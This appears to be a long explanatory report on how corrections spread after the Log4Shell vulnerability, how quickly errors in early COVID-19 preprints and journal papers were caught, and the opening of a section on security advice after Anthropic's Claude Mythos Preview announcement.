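The replacement stopgap, deleting the JNDI component, also had a side effect. Brugman reported in *Interpolations in config file stop functioning when JndiLookup.class is removed* that deleting it from version 2.16.0 stopped lookups from working in configuration files. Apache now recommends the deletion for any release except 2.16.0, probably for this reason.

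### How dangerous was the remaining flaw?

Apache raised its severity score for CVE-2021-45046 from 3.7 to 9.0 in two days. Its maintainers had assumed that an attacker could only crash a program that used version 2.15.0, since that version let JNDI contact only the local machine. Researchers then found ways around that restriction and ran their own code on several operating systems, including macOS and three versions of Linux. Apache changed the score on 16 December, according to *Log4j Vulnerability CVE-2021-45046 Now a Critical 9.0* (2021), a post on the software company Mend's website. By then, Marttila's statement of 14 December that nobody knew of a way to run code on 2.15.0 was out of date.

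A new score also takes time to spread. NIST, which runs the US government's vulnerability database, changed its score on 21 December, according to SolarWinds. The correction reached people who read Apache's page after about two days, and people who relied on the US database after seven. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that some organisations had used these scores to decide what to do first, though a score cannot account for how a particular organisation uses the software.

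Meanwhile, many people had concluded that they had to start again. On 18 December, the security writer Miessler (2021) responded with *The Subsequent Waves of log4j Vulnerabilities Aren’t as Bad as People Think*. He credited a researcher known as d0nut with noticing that the later flaws affected only programs with non-default logging settings. Miessler wrote that people who had installed 2.15.0 or changed the setting, and had confirmed that their configuration was standard, "might be able to sleep for a bit", but that this applied only to the flaws known at the time.

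Miessler was right about 2.15.0. Apache's description limits the flaw to "certain non-default configurations", and Apache later said the shorter notation was safe, so fewer programs were vulnerable than it had first announced. The high score is consistent with his view, because Apache rates each flaw by its worst possible effect on any system, even if the attack is impossible on most systems.

His advice was weaker for people who had relied on the setting, because they could be vulnerable even with a default layout if their program wrote its messages by one of the methods the setting missed. Non-default layouts were not necessarily rare, since Menon described layout lookups as common. An operator who had bought a program from a vendor might also have had no easy way to check how it built its logs. Nobody seems to have measured how many programs had the risky layout, so the size of the unnecessary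 alarm is unknown.

The same argument has come up again over a newer report. In *A Reported Log4j RCE Is More Complicated Than It Looks* (2026), Sonatype distinguishes what an attacker can technically do with a reported Log4j flaw from the risk it poses in practice.

### How the correction travelled

Grabowski's announcement reached the oss-security mailing list at 16:52 UTC on 14 December. About four hours later, Marinho's post for the SANS Internet Storm Center explained why the setting had failed, quoting a fuller text from Apache's security page. The post repeated Apache's mistake about the shorter notation. Its muddled closing advice also made 2.15.0 sound safe by telling readers to delete the JNDI component if they "could not upgrade to versions 2.15.0 or 2.16.0".

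The correction reached the North American network operators' mailing list, NANOG, at 22:43 UTC, just under six hours after the announcement. Hilliard (2021), in *Log4j mitigation*, quoted the two withdrawn instructions, one for each way of changing the setting, and then gave the two current ones, including "upgrade to 2.16.0 (not 2.15.0)". This was probably the most useful version for busy readers, who could compare the old instructions with what they had typed a few days earlier.

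Carnegie Mellon recommended the setting in a notice published on 13 December. It removed a related instruction on 14 December and the setting itself on 15 December, and told readers that "the original remediation guidance is no longer effective". It kept the deleted wording in a revision history at the bottom of the page, so people who had followed it could recognise what they had done. On 14 December the university also warned readers not to rely on a newer version of Java. Bechler had corrected Apache's claim about this four days earlier, on the mailing list where Apache made it.

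The university could reach its readers more easily than Apache could, because it knew who some of them were. It e-mailed people who had obtained certificates from it or registered machines that appeared to run web services. By 16 December it had also added a button for subscribing to updates.

On 12 December, the security consultancy NCC Group released a free tool that switched off JNDI lookups inside a running program (Dileo, 2021, *log4j-jndi-be-gone*). On 16 December, Dileo revised the post announcing the tool to explain how the official measures had failed. The tool needed no repair because it disabled the JNDI function wherever the request came from, though it did not prevent crashes.

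The revised post still contained some of the old advice. Dileo added a paragraph explaining that the setting failed with some layouts, but left in an earlier sentence saying it turned off all lookups. Near the end, he still told users of newer versions that the tool was no replacement for the setting. A reader who skipped to the instructions could have missed the new warning and trusted the setting.

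### Shared lists of affected products

People could only install a new Log4j if they knew they had it. Log4j was often buried inside other companies' products, so organisations had to find out from each vendor whether a product was affected and whether a fix existed. Several groups pooled the answers in public lists, like the one kept by the Dutch agency NCSC-NL. CISA opened its own list on GitHub on 13 December with help from NCSC-NL and the British researcher Kevin Beaumont. Many other researchers then submitted products to it.

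The lists saved organisations from each having to contact the same vendors. The Cyber Safety Review Board described CISA's list as well received but reported no check of its entries, and nobody seems to have published an error rate for either list.

Such lists can be wrong even when every contributor is honest. A vendor that had moved its product to 2.15.0 could report it as fixed on 13 December, but the entry would have needed changing the next day. Carnegie Mellon told its staff to check that a vendor's fix took account of Apache's latest advice before relying on it. A product could also be missing from a list either because it was safe or because nobody had asked about it.

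Carnegie Mellon linked readers to five lists: CISA's, the Dutch agency's, one from the CERT Coordination Center (a US body that handles reports of software flaws), and two by volunteers. If a vendor changed its statement, the people maintaining each list had to notice. CISA's list and the Dutch agency's both have a dated history on GitHub, so a researcher could still measure how often contributors corrected entries and how long the corrections took.

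### What the Cyber Safety Review Board found

The US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board to study major security incidents, and Log4Shell was its first case. The board heard from nearly 80 organisations and individuals for its July 2022 report. It praised Apache for recognising how serious the flaw was, and companies and governments for producing advice quickly, but found that many organisations had still not fully patched.

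One US cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, about a year's work for 16 people. The figure does not separate first-time repairs from work that staff repeated when the advice changed, but the Board found that later guidance replaced some of the stopgaps and required additional resources. Organisations also had to keep reading new announcements to learn which version to install. On 17 December, CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to deal with Log4j within two weeks, and Apache released version 2.17.0 the same day.

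The patching effort delayed other important work, including the response to other software flaws. The Board also warned that exhaustion could drive security staff out of the profession. The benefits are harder to document, and the Board could not tell how much harm the patching had prevented. Exploitation was lower than many experts had predicted, so some of the work may look excessive in hindsight, but the patching may also be why exploitation was lower.

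Organisations coped best if they already knew where they used Log4j and had a practised way to assess a new threat. The Board spoke to groups representing organisations that used software bills of materials, which list the components inside a program, and none reported having found Log4j that way. Many security specialists had hoped these lists would show organisations where they used a component, but the lists often lacked version numbers and suppliers filled them in differently.

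Many of the people the Board interviewed had first heard of the flaw on social media, especially Twitter. Some said unverified accounts had occasionally published information before governments and established companies did. CISA avoided part of the delay through a partnership with large technology companies, which gave it 17 threat analyses days before publishing them. The Board recommended that CISA check sources and coordinate official messages during future incidents.

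Pressure from a regulator may also have helped. On 4 January 2022 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, warned that it could take legal action against companies that failed to protect customers' data from Log4j attacks. The Board heard anecdotal reports that the warning prompted a lot of repair work.

The Board was more worried about what might happen to people who report flaws. News reports claimed that China's industry ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba because the company was slow to tell the ministry about Log4Shell. The Board could not confirm the reason, but thought that punishing a company whose engineer had acted responsibly would discourage others from warning software makers privately.

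### Vulnerable copies still in use

The Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. Sonatype's *Log4j in 2025* (2025), the most recent large count, reports that programmers downloaded Log4j from Maven Central about 300 million times in 2025, and that about 13% of those downloads, or nearly 40 million, still contained Log4Shell.

The share of Log4j downloads that were critically vulnerable fell and then levelled off. ITPro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable* reported, from Sonatype's data, that 43% of the first 10 million or so downloads after the disclosure were critically vulnerable. The figure was 40% in 2022 and 13% in 2024, according to SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of Log4j still being used nearly 3 years later*. A year later it was still 13%. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* estimates that about 95% of the vulnerable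 components of all kinds that programmers download already have a safer version available.

The 2024 figure is a share of downloads, although SC Media reported it as a share of active installations. The two can differ because one automated system can download the same file every day, and a forgotten server can run an old copy for years without downloading anything. Sonatype also sells tools for managing software components, so it benefits if customers worry about those components.

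Two security companies have counted programs instead. Two years after the disclosure, the testing company Veracode examined 38,278 applications that used Log4j and found the original flaw in 2.8% of them, according to ITPro's *Log4j*. A further 3.8% ran version 2.17.0, so their owners had followed the advice of 17 December but had not installed the last update, which fixed a much less serious flaw. ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?* reports that Contrast Security found vulnerable versions in 12% of Java applications in late 2024. The two results are hard to compare because the companies studied different customers and may have counted different versions as vulnerable.

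Some of these copies are still causing harm. In October 2026, Antipov reported on the Russian site SecurityLab, in *Пятилетняя дыра открыла хакеру доступ к серверам с 6,8 миллиона документов*, that an intruder had used the flaw to reach servers holding 6.8 million documents. Investigators had not found signs of mass copying. A fix had been available since December 2021.

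## Were errors in early COVID-19 preprints caught faster than errors in journals?

In the best-known cases, critics caught errors in preprints somewhat faster than errors in journals, but these cases include only papers that drew wide attention. Scientists criticized one preprint on the day it appeared, and its authors withdrew it two days later. A flawed paper in *The Lancet* was retracted after 13 days, and another journal took almost five years to retract an influential paper on the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine. Most preprints drew no comments on the sites that hosted them. Some of the most widely followed mistaken advice, to disinfect shopping and parcels, came from a correct laboratory result.

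### Two flawed papers in one weekend

On Friday 31 January 2020, Pradhan, Pandey and colleagues in New Delhi posted *Uncanny similarity of unique inserts in the 2019-nCoV spike protein to HIV-1* (2020) on bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology. They suggested that the new coronavirus shared pieces of its sequence with HIV. They had compared its spike protein, which it uses to enter cells, with that of the SARS virus and found four inserts, short runs of amino acids (the units of a protein) that the SARS virus lacked. When they searched a database of virus sequences for each insert, they found a similar run in HIV every time. They accepted that a single match could be chance but thought four matches "unlikely to be fortuitous".

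Such short runs easily match by chance. Two of the inserts were only six amino acids long. Proteins use 20 kinds of amino acid, so there are 20⁶, or 64 million, possible runs of six, and the public databases hold billions of amino acids. In *HIV-1 did not contribute to the 2019-nCoV genome*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2020) searched a database covering all kinds of organisms. For both six-unit inserts, the 100 best matches were all exact, and none came from HIV. The other two inserts resembled HIV only if gaps in the sequence were ignored. Xiao and colleagues also found three of the four inserts, in the same or similar form, in bat coronaviruses that scientists had sequenced before the outbreak, so the virus need not have acquired them from HIV.

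Scientists made several of these points on the first day. But the preprint spread before the criticism did, according to BuzzFeed News' *Shoddy Coronavirus Studies Are Going Viral And Stoking Panic*. A scientist in India told more than 200,000 Twitter followers that the paper hinted at a designed virus, and the blog ZeroHedge used it to promote a bioweapon theory. Russell Neches, a viral ecology researcher who was asking colleagues to review coronavirus preprints, regretted that the page had no comments from scientists in the first hours, when it was getting a lot of attention. BioRxiv's co-founder John Inglis told Kupferschmidt (2020), in *A completely new culture of doing research*, that it had 90 critical comments within 48 hours. The authors withdrew the paper on Sunday 2 February. In a note quoted in Sadler's *The Covid-19 outbreak highlights the potential of preprints*, they promised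 to revise it in response to the comments. Xiao and colleagues published their rebuttal on 14 February, so the formal correction in a journal took two weeks.

The paper kept circulating after it was withdrawn. Reuters counted more than 17,000 tweets about it and coverage by at least 25 news outlets, according to The Open Notebook's *Problems with Preprints* (2020). The original text stayed online with "withdrawn" across each page. Coda Story reported that Luc Montagnier, a Nobel laureate in medicine, repeatedly cited the paper to support a theory that Chinese scientists had made the virus.

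bioRxiv already told readers that its papers had not passed peer review. After this episode Inglis and his co-founder Richard Sever added a more prominent yellow banner to every manuscript, according to a news report reposted as dineshr's *Coronavirus Tests Science’s Need for Speed Limits* (2020). It warned readers not to treat coronavirus preprints as conclusive, use them to guide medical practice or report them as established fact. Sources disagree on when it went up, but Kupferschmidt described prominent notices on both bioRxiv and its medical counterpart, medRxiv, on 26 February.

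On 30 January, the day before the HIV preprint appeared, the peer-reviewed *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) published a letter with a comparable mistake. The letter suggested that a Chinese woman without symptoms had infected people in Germany, but its authors had not spoken to her. When someone did, they learned that she had had some symptoms. The error had already reached policy within a day, because US officials cited the letter when they declared a public health emergency on 31 January.

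Critics found the flaw within days, about as fast as they found the flaws in the HIV preprint. But the journal added the new information in an appendix instead of withdrawing the letter. Eric Rubin, the journal's editor, defended the pace to Kupferschmidt, saying that doctors in a crisis were better served by getting the best available information quickly than by getting perfect information too late. Although the letter's evidence did not hold up, later research confirmed its broad warning that people can pass on the virus before they have symptoms.

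### Fifty positive tests in Santa Clara

In the spring of 2020 nobody knew how many people had caught the virus without taking a test. The more infections there had been for a given number of deaths, the lower the estimated risk of death for each infected person. On 3 and 4 April a Stanford-led team tested 3,330 people in Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies, which the body makes after an infection, and 50 tested positive.

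Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues posted *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* on medRxiv on 17 April 2020. They estimated that between 48,000 and 81,000 people in the county had caught the virus, 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases, and that 0.12% to 0.2% of infected people died.

The problem was that the test could give false positives, meaning positive results for uninfected people. A test's specificity is the share of uninfected people who correctly test negative. The manufacturer had tried the kit on 371 blood samples from before the pandemic, and two tested positive. Stanford tested 30 more, and none did. The combined false-positive rate was two in 401, or 0.5%.

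A rate of 0.5% sounds negligible, but almost everybody in the survey was uninfected, so nearly all of the 3,330 people had a chance to produce a false positive. Half a percent of 3,330 is about 17 people, a third of the 50 positives. And two errors are too few to fix the rate precisely. The team's own 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably consistent with the data, ran from 0.1% to 1.7%:

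| False-positive rate | False positives expected among 3,330 people | Positives left out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (best case in the interval) | 3 | 47 |
| 0.5% (the team's estimate) | 17 | 33 |
| 1.5% | 50 | 0 |
| 1.7% (worst case in the interval) | 57 | 0 |

So, given the data, every positive result could have been false. The same kit would have worked well where infections were common. It detected about 80% of true cases, so if 30% of the 3,330 people had caught the virus, it would have found about 800 of them and added only 12 false positives.

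The standard correction subtracts the false positives and then allows for the infections that the test misses:

share infected = (share testing positive − false-positive rate) ÷ (share of infections detected − false-positive rate)

With the survey's numbers, this is (1.5% − 0.5%) ÷ (80.3% − 0.5%), or about 1.25%. The published estimates were two to three times higher, mainly because the team first reweighted the sample to match the county's postcodes, sexes and ethnic groups. Hispanic residents, for example, made up 26% of the county but 8% of the sample, so each Hispanic participant counted for more. Reweighting raised the share testing positive from 1.5% to 2.8%.

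Bendavid and colleagues warned that if the test's specificity was below 97.9%, their estimate would fall from 2.8% to under 1% and its range would include zero. They calculated this threshold from the reweighted figure of 2.8%, and it lay just outside their interval for specificity, which made the finding look safe. On the raw count, false positives could account for all 50 positive tests at a specificity of 98.5%, well inside the interval.

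#### What the critics found

Hypothesis, an annotation service, holds copies of the comments readers left on medRxiv, some from the day of posting. The most common objection was to recruiting participants through Facebook advertisements, because tests were scarce and people who suspected they had already had the disease had a stronger reason to reply. One commenter asked whether the team had asked people if they had been sick in the past couple of months. The survey did ask about earlier symptoms, but the team did not adjust its estimate for the answers. A small number of people who volunteered because they suspected a past infection would have been enough to distort the result, since the 33 positives that remain after subtracting the expected false ones represent only about 40 infected people.

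Early the next morning a commenter called mendel explained the false-positive problem and noted that, with 50 positives spread over some 60 postcodes, chance could greatly affect the results. Mendel also noted that the team had not reweighted by age, although age is the strongest predictor of death from COVID-19. On 20 April another commenter found a mistake in the formula for the margin of error. The team had divided all the uncertainty, including the uncertainty about the test, by the survey's sample size of 3,330, although the test data came from only 401 samples. The published range was therefore much too narrow.

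Some readers defended the study. One argued that critics were questioning its every assumption while accepting gloomier studies that researchers had rushed out with no more care, and that the conclusion would matter even if the true figure was half as large. Many commenters seemed to judge the paper by what it implied about lockdowns, but the arithmetic about false positives is valid whatever a critic's motives.

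#### The revision

Bendavid and colleagues posted a second version on 30 April, 13 days after the first. They had collected results for the kit from 13 sets of known negative samples, 3,324 in all, and again found a specificity of 99.5%. The interval was now much narrower, 99.2% to 99.7%, which implies 10 to 27 false positives in the survey. If those samples were a fair guide to the kit's performance, at least about 23 of the 50 positives were real, and the claim that all of them could be false no longer held.

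The other criticisms led to larger changes. The team now estimated that 1.2% of people had been infected, or 2.8% after reweighting, and corrected the range for the second figure from 2.2–3.4% to 1.3–4.7%. The physician Michael Kohn, who had also reviewed the first version, commented that the new interval was three times as wide because of a plain error in the calculation. The conclusion that infection "is much more widespread" than the case count indicated became "may be much more widespread". The team named a possible bias towards people curious about a past infection as the main limitation. It still held that infections far outnumbered confirmed cases, and even its lower estimate, 23,000 infections against 956 cases, was a 24-fold difference.

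A day before the revision, Bennett and Steyvers (2020) reanalysed the original data in *Estimating COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* and concluded that the method had overestimated infections. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* lists two reanalyses with ranges of 0.27% to 3.21% and 0% to 2.1%. The Johns Hopkins review *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* concluded that the data did not support the 50- to 85-fold claim.

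A separate survey suggested a much lower figure. *SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence and neutralizing activity in donor and patient blood* reports antibodies in 0.1% of 1,000 blood donors and 0.26% of 387 hospital patients in the San Francisco Bay Area in early April. At these rates, a county of about 1.9 million people would have 2,000 to 5,000 infections, two to five times the confirmed cases. This weakens the Stanford estimate but doesn't replace it, because blood donors and hospital patients are not typical residents either.

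Critics had publicly raised most of their objections within three days, and the authors had responded within two weeks. The peer-reviewed version, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), appeared in the *International Journal of Epidemiology* 13 months after the preprint. The original figures still circulated after the revision. On 3 May, a commenter on medRxiv quoted a *Wall Street Journal* passage that gave the original death rate of 0.12% to 0.2%.

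### Surgisphere's missing data

In May 2020 two leading medical journals, the NEJM and *The Lancet*, published studies based on data that nobody outside one company had seen. Surgisphere, a small American firm, said it had collected patient records from hundreds of hospitals around the world. The NEJM study, published on 1 May, used these records to examine whether heart and blood-pressure drugs affected deaths from COVID-19. The larger *Lancet* study, published on 22 May, covered about 96,000 patients in 671 hospitals and reported that those who received hydroxychloroquine or the related drug chloroquine were more likely to die.

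The Lancet paper changed policy within days. On 25 May the World Health Organization (WHO) announced a pause in the hydroxychloroquine part of its international drug trial. Researchers running other trials of the drug had urgent reasons to read the paper closely. Besançon and colleagues cite a count of 218 registered hydroxychloroquine trials by 26 April.

On 28 May more than 100 researchers signed an open letter to the authors and the journal's editor. They complained that the authors had shared no data or code and had not named the participating hospitals or even their countries. They also found it hard to believe that patients on different continents had such similar health problems, or that a large share of Africa's known cases had passed through hospitals with advanced electronic systems, as the records implied. *The Guardian*'s Australian edition found that the study counted 73 deaths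 in Australia by 21 April, when the country had recorded 67. Surgisphere replied that it had placed an Asian hospital in the wrong region, and *The Lancet* corrected the regional figures at the end of May.

None of these critics had the data, so they compared the paper's totals with public statistics, which the journal's reviewers could also have done. Three of the Lancet paper's four authors, all except Surgisphere's founder, then asked for an independent audit, but the company refused to hand over the full records. The authors said they could not independently analyse the data behind their conclusion, according to TechYes' *Hydroxychloroquine study retraction shows the problems of speedy science*. Both journals published expressions of concern at the start of June and retracted the papers on 4 June, the day after the WHO resumed its trial.

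A University at Buffalo (2020) article argued that the scrutiny and the retractions showed science working. Ivan Oransky, co-founder of Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers, was less reassured. He told the Los Angeles Times (2020) that the retractions were a wake-up call, "but we've had the wake-up call for years". The newspaper also reported that Donald Trump's re-election campaign used the affair to accuse the press and the journal of trying to discredit Trump, who had promoted the drug.

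Oransky's view fits the evidence better. The correction was fast because so many specialists had a stake in this drug and worked in public after publication, much as the critics of the Santa Clara preprint had. Peer review contributed little to the correction. The paper's most practical claim also needed a proper test rather than a retraction. In July, a large randomised trial in Britain found that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths among hospital patients. The full results first appeared as a preprint.

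Surgisphere's data also appeared in a preprint. In April, several of the same authors had posted a paper on SSRN, another server, reporting that the antiparasitic drug ivermectin greatly reduced deaths. Peru's health ministry added ivermectin to its treatment advice in May, drawing on a report that cited this preprint. The preprint later disappeared from the server without a formal retraction notice like those the two journals published.

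### How long each correction took

The table measures correction lag from publication to withdrawal or retraction. For the two papers that were neither withdrawn nor retracted, it measures the lag to the first revision or added note. In every case, public criticism came before the correction.

| Paper | Where it appeared | Outcome | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV-like inserts | bioRxiv, 31 January 2020 | Withdrawn 2 February | 2 days |
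| Infection from a woman without symptoms | NEJM, 30 January 2020 | Appendix, by 26 February | Under 4 weeks |
| Hydroxychloroquine treatment | *International Journal of Antimicrobial Agents*, 20 March 2020 | Retracted December 2024 | 4 years 9 months |
| Santa Clara antibodies | medRxiv, 17 April 2020 | Revised 30 April | 13 days |
| Heart drugs (Surgisphere) | NEJM, 1 May 2020 | Retracted 4 June | 34 days |
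| Hydroxychloroquine deaths (Surgisphere) | *The Lancet*, 22 May 2020 | Retracted 4 June | 13 days |

The third row is the French study that made hydroxychloroquine famous. Besançon and colleagues note that it lacked an adequate control group, that the researchers did not measure the outcomes they had registered in advance, and that the principal investigator responded to critics by denouncing a "dictatorship of the methodologists". *Fast error correction*, an article in the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, reports that the journal accepted the paper one day after receiving it. The paper had also circulated as a preprint, and scientists around the world criticised it within weeks. So open criticism alone could not force a correction when the researchers refused to concede and the journal was slow to act.

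Six papers are too few to establish an average, but they suggest why preprints can be quicker to correct. Researchers can withdraw a preprint or post a new version whenever they like, while a journal usually has to investigate first. Oransky and Adam Marcus, the other founder of Retraction Watch, wrote that journals can take months or years to correct bad research, if they ever do. In the Surgisphere case, extreme public pressure reduced that to days.

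### Most preprints drew no comments

Fraser, Brierley and colleagues (2021), in *The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research*, measured how unusual the famous cases were. They counted more than 125,000 scientific articles on COVID-19 in the first ten months of 2020, including 30,260 preprints. They then compared the 10,232 COVID-19 preprints on bioRxiv and medRxiv with 34,271 preprints on other subjects posted there in the same months.

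Readers commented on 15.9% of the COVID-19 preprints and 3.1% of the others, but about 8,600 COVID-19 preprints had no comments. The Santa Clara paper alone had 582 and the HIV paper 129. Comments became rarer as the pandemic went on. Most preprints also remained in their first version, so their authors had not used the servers' simplest way to correct errors, which is to post a new version. However, the study may have been too short to catch later revisions.

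Scientists also discussed preprints on Twitter, in private groups and on independent review sites, so a preprint with no comments on the server may still have been checked. Almost 99% of the COVID-19 preprints had at least one tweet besides the server's automatic one, but most tweets share a link without examining the methods. Comments on the server may not be much better as a substitute for review. Fraser and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of bioRxiv comments, from September 2019, which found very few that resembled a referee's report. Several members of Fraser's team disclosed that they worked or volunteered for organisations that promote preprints, so they had no obvious reason to understate the amount of checking.

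The public also focused on different papers from the ones scientists used. Only one of the preprints among the ten most shared on Twitter, in the news or on blogs was also among the ten most cited by other researchers. So the crowd mostly examined controversial papers, and a mistake in a dull but useful paper could easily go unnoticed.

### What peer review changed

If reviewers routinely caught serious errors in preprints, the published versions should reach different conclusions. Brierley, Nanni and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic*, using 184 preprints that journals had published by the end of April 2020. Four team members compared each preprint's abstract with the published one and graded every change in meaning.

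In these small samples, 15 of 87 COVID-19 abstracts (17.2%) and seven of 97 others (7.2%) had a major change to a main conclusion. Only one of the 184 published abstracts contradicted its preprint. More than half of the abstracts had minor changes that strengthened, softened or slightly altered a conclusion, and about a quarter of the COVID-19 abstracts had no meaningful change.

These results suggest that peer review rarely overturned a preprint, but the sample is biased in preprints' favour. By the end of April, journals had published only 4% of the COVID-19 preprints, and those published so quickly were probably among the better ones. Papers that reviewers rejected as hopeless could not enter the sample. Some changes to abstracts may also reflect new data rather than corrected errors. Brierley and colleagues could not count the mistakes that reviewers missed, so the Surgisphere papers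 would have looked stable by their method.

Outsiders also can't easily see what the reviewers did, because journals published the reviewers' reports for only 3.4% of the COVID-19 papers in the sample. Anyone can still read the arguments about the Santa Clara survey, but the reports that *The Lancet* relied on to accept the Surgisphere paper were private.

### Why retraction counts mislead

*Review paper highlights substandard COVID-19 research* (Collins, 2020) summarises a review in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* that listed 33 COVID-19 papers that had been retracted or withdrawn, or had raised serious doubts, by the end of July 2020. Nineteen were journal articles and 14 were preprints.

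Journals had more failures in total, but they also published far more papers. By Fraser's count, preprints made up about 35% of the COVID-19 literature at the end of April and 25% at the end of October, but accounted for 42% of the list. A preprint was therefore roughly 1.4 to 2.2 times as likely as a journal article to appear on it. Preprints may have been worse, people may have examined them more closely, or authors may have found them easier to withdraw, and we can't tell from these figures which explanation is right.

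The lists also miss other kinds of correction. The Santa Clara team revised its preprint without withdrawing it, and the NEJM added an appendix to its letter, so neither would necessarily count as a retraction. The French hydroxychloroquine study was not retracted until 2024. Not every retraction concerns a scientific mistake. Of the 29 retracted or questioned papers that Besançon and colleagues examined, only eight were listed because of their analysis or design, and in two of those the authors themselves wanted to do more analysis.

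Pesquisa FAPESP describes several papers withdrawn for different reasons. Chinese and American researchers withdrew a medRxiv paper on the first weeks of the outbreak to redo their analysis because the epidemic had grown so much. Researchers at Imperial College London had used its data in a journal article and asked the journal to remove the data, though this did not change their forecasts. French doctors withdrew a journal report about contaminated dialysis fluid after learning that the patient did not have COVID-19. Another French team removed a hydroxychloroquine preprint after nine days, citing the controversy over the drug and a need to review the data.

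Journals withdrew other papers without explanation. A Chinese epidemiology journal published an article on false positive tests on 5 March 2020 and retracted it two days later. The article vanished from the internet, so nobody could check whether it contained an error. Another Chinese journal withdrew a paper suggesting that the virus could travel about five metres through the air. Health agencies later accepted that the virus can travel farther than the two metres in their early advice. *Nature* reported at the time that such retractions might be connected to the Chinese government's control over research on the disease. Measured by correction lag alone, a paper that disappears in two days looks as successful as the HIV preprint, where readers could see every objection.

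### From a laboratory result to disinfected shopping

The mistakes described so far were in the findings themselves, but the advice to disinfect surfaces went wrong when a finding was turned into guidance. Neither peer reviewers nor online commenters were well placed to catch that mistake.

On 10 March 2020 medRxiv posted a study by US government scientists and colleagues of how long the virus survives in the air and on different materials. They put a measured dose on each material and tested at intervals whether any virus could still infect cells. They still found infectious virus after 72 hours on plastic, but none after 24 hours on cardboard or four hours on copper. The NEJM published the study a week later. By Fraser's count, the preprint had appeared in 354 news articles by the end of October, more than three times as many as the HIV paper.

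The measurements were sound, and later work did not overturn them. Traces of live virus were detectable on plastic for up to 72 hours, but by then the amount had fallen roughly a thousandfold. The experiment also did not measure how much virus a sick person leaves on a door handle, how much of it a hand picks up or how much then reaches the nose. People needed all of these numbers to judge the danger of a shopping bag.

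The US public health agency, the CDC, advised households to disinfect frequently touched surfaces every day. A Michigan doctor's video on how to wipe down groceries drew millions of viewers, and some families left parcels outside for days. These precautions were defensible in the first weeks, since nobody knew how the virus mostly spread and disinfectant is cheap. But they took time and money, and they drew attention away from ventilation and masks, which protect against virus in the air.

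The main challenge came from Emanuel Goldman, a microbiologist at Rutgers University who was not involved in the original research. In July 2020 he argued in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* that the laboratory studies had started with far more virus than a cough or sneeze would leave on a surface. By then the CDC had begun to play down surfaces on its website. On 5 April 2021 it estimated that touching a contaminated surface carries less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of infection, and said that ordinary cleaning was enough in most situations. The study was right and did not need to be retracted, but this official downgrading came almost 13 months after the preprint, compared with two days for the HIV paper.

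Official advice also cited preprints. Fraser and colleagues examined 81 COVID-19 policy documents from the WHO, the European disease control agency and the British parliament's science office. Of these, 52 cited preprints, though preprints usually made up less than a fifth of the references. A citation does not show whether officials had checked the paper or relied on it, but it means that corrections to preprints mattered to people who wrote guidance.

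On 28 February 2020, members of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, opened a thread for practical advice on the coronavirus and asked contributors to explain why each suggestion should work. One popular proposal was to cover often-touched surfaces with copper tape, because viruses die faster on copper. The March experiment confirmed this, but the tape became much less useful once surfaces turned out to matter little for transmission. Another proposal was to buy a pulse oximeter, a finger clip that measures oxygen in the blood, because COVID-19 patients can become dangerously short of oxygen before they feel breathless. In late 2020, England's health service began lending oximeters to high-risk patients to use at home.

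## What did security experts advise after Claude Mythos Preview, and how did the advice hold up?

Security experts advised companies to search their own software for flaws with AI, prepare for many more patches and strengthen ordinary defences. That advice has mostly held up, and so has the forecast behind it, that AI models anyone can download would catch up within six months to a year. The statistics used to support the advice were much weaker. The most quoted one compares years that aren't comparable, and another came from a laboratory test on a single browser. The recommended timetable also had companies adopting AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) before they had finished securing those agents.

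### What Anthropic announced

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. The model could also write exploits and combine several flaws into one attack. In a test on the Firefox browser it produced 181 working exploits, while Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two.

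Anthropic chose staged access, which means giving a new model to selected users before, or instead of, the public. Under Project Glasswing, it let some technology companies, operators of critical infrastructure and maintainers of free software use the model to find and patch flaws in their own products. Like the Heartbleed embargo, this gave some organisations a head start. But an embargo covers one known flaw for a few days, whereas Glasswing covered flaws nobody had found yet, and its head start could last only until somebody else built a similar model.

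After 7 April, most of the flaws were still secret and had no patch, so anyone writing guidance had to tell organisations how to prepare for problems they could not name. The guidance therefore looked more like a management plan than a repair notice. After Heartbleed and Log4Shell, by contrast, operators knew which program was at fault and which version to install.

### A briefing written over one weekend

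The best-known advice was the "Mythos-ready" briefing, which SANS Institute published with the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and two other groups. The draft is dated 12 April, five days after the announcement. Its lead authors were Gadi Evron, who runs the security company Knostic, Robert T. Lee of SANS and Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance.

Many contributors had been through a shock like this before. Jen Easterly ran CISA during Log4Shell, and Heather Adkins, Chris Inglis, Rob Joyce and Katie Moussouris sat on the Cyber Safety Review Board that investigated it.

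The publishers report more than 60 contributors and 250 reviewers, but the briefing names about 75 reviewers, those willing to appear publicly. Outsiders cannot tell who the others were or how much each of them read that weekend. Most of the named reviewers were heads of security, who could judge whether the advice was workable, but checking statistics is a different task. One reviewer, Sergej Epp, had created the briefing's most quoted statistic.

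Some contributors also had products to sell. The first recommended action lists several tools for finding flaws, including one from Knostic, whose chief executive and chief technologist worked on the briefing. That tool is open source, and the list also includes tools from Anthropic, OpenAI and others, so Knostic's commercial advantage was probably small.

The draft's list of reviewers ends with a disclaimer that the materials "may not be relied upon for any purpose". Lawyers often ask for such wording, but it conflicts with the briefing's purpose, which was to give a head of security a plan for Monday morning.

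### Thirteen risks and eleven actions

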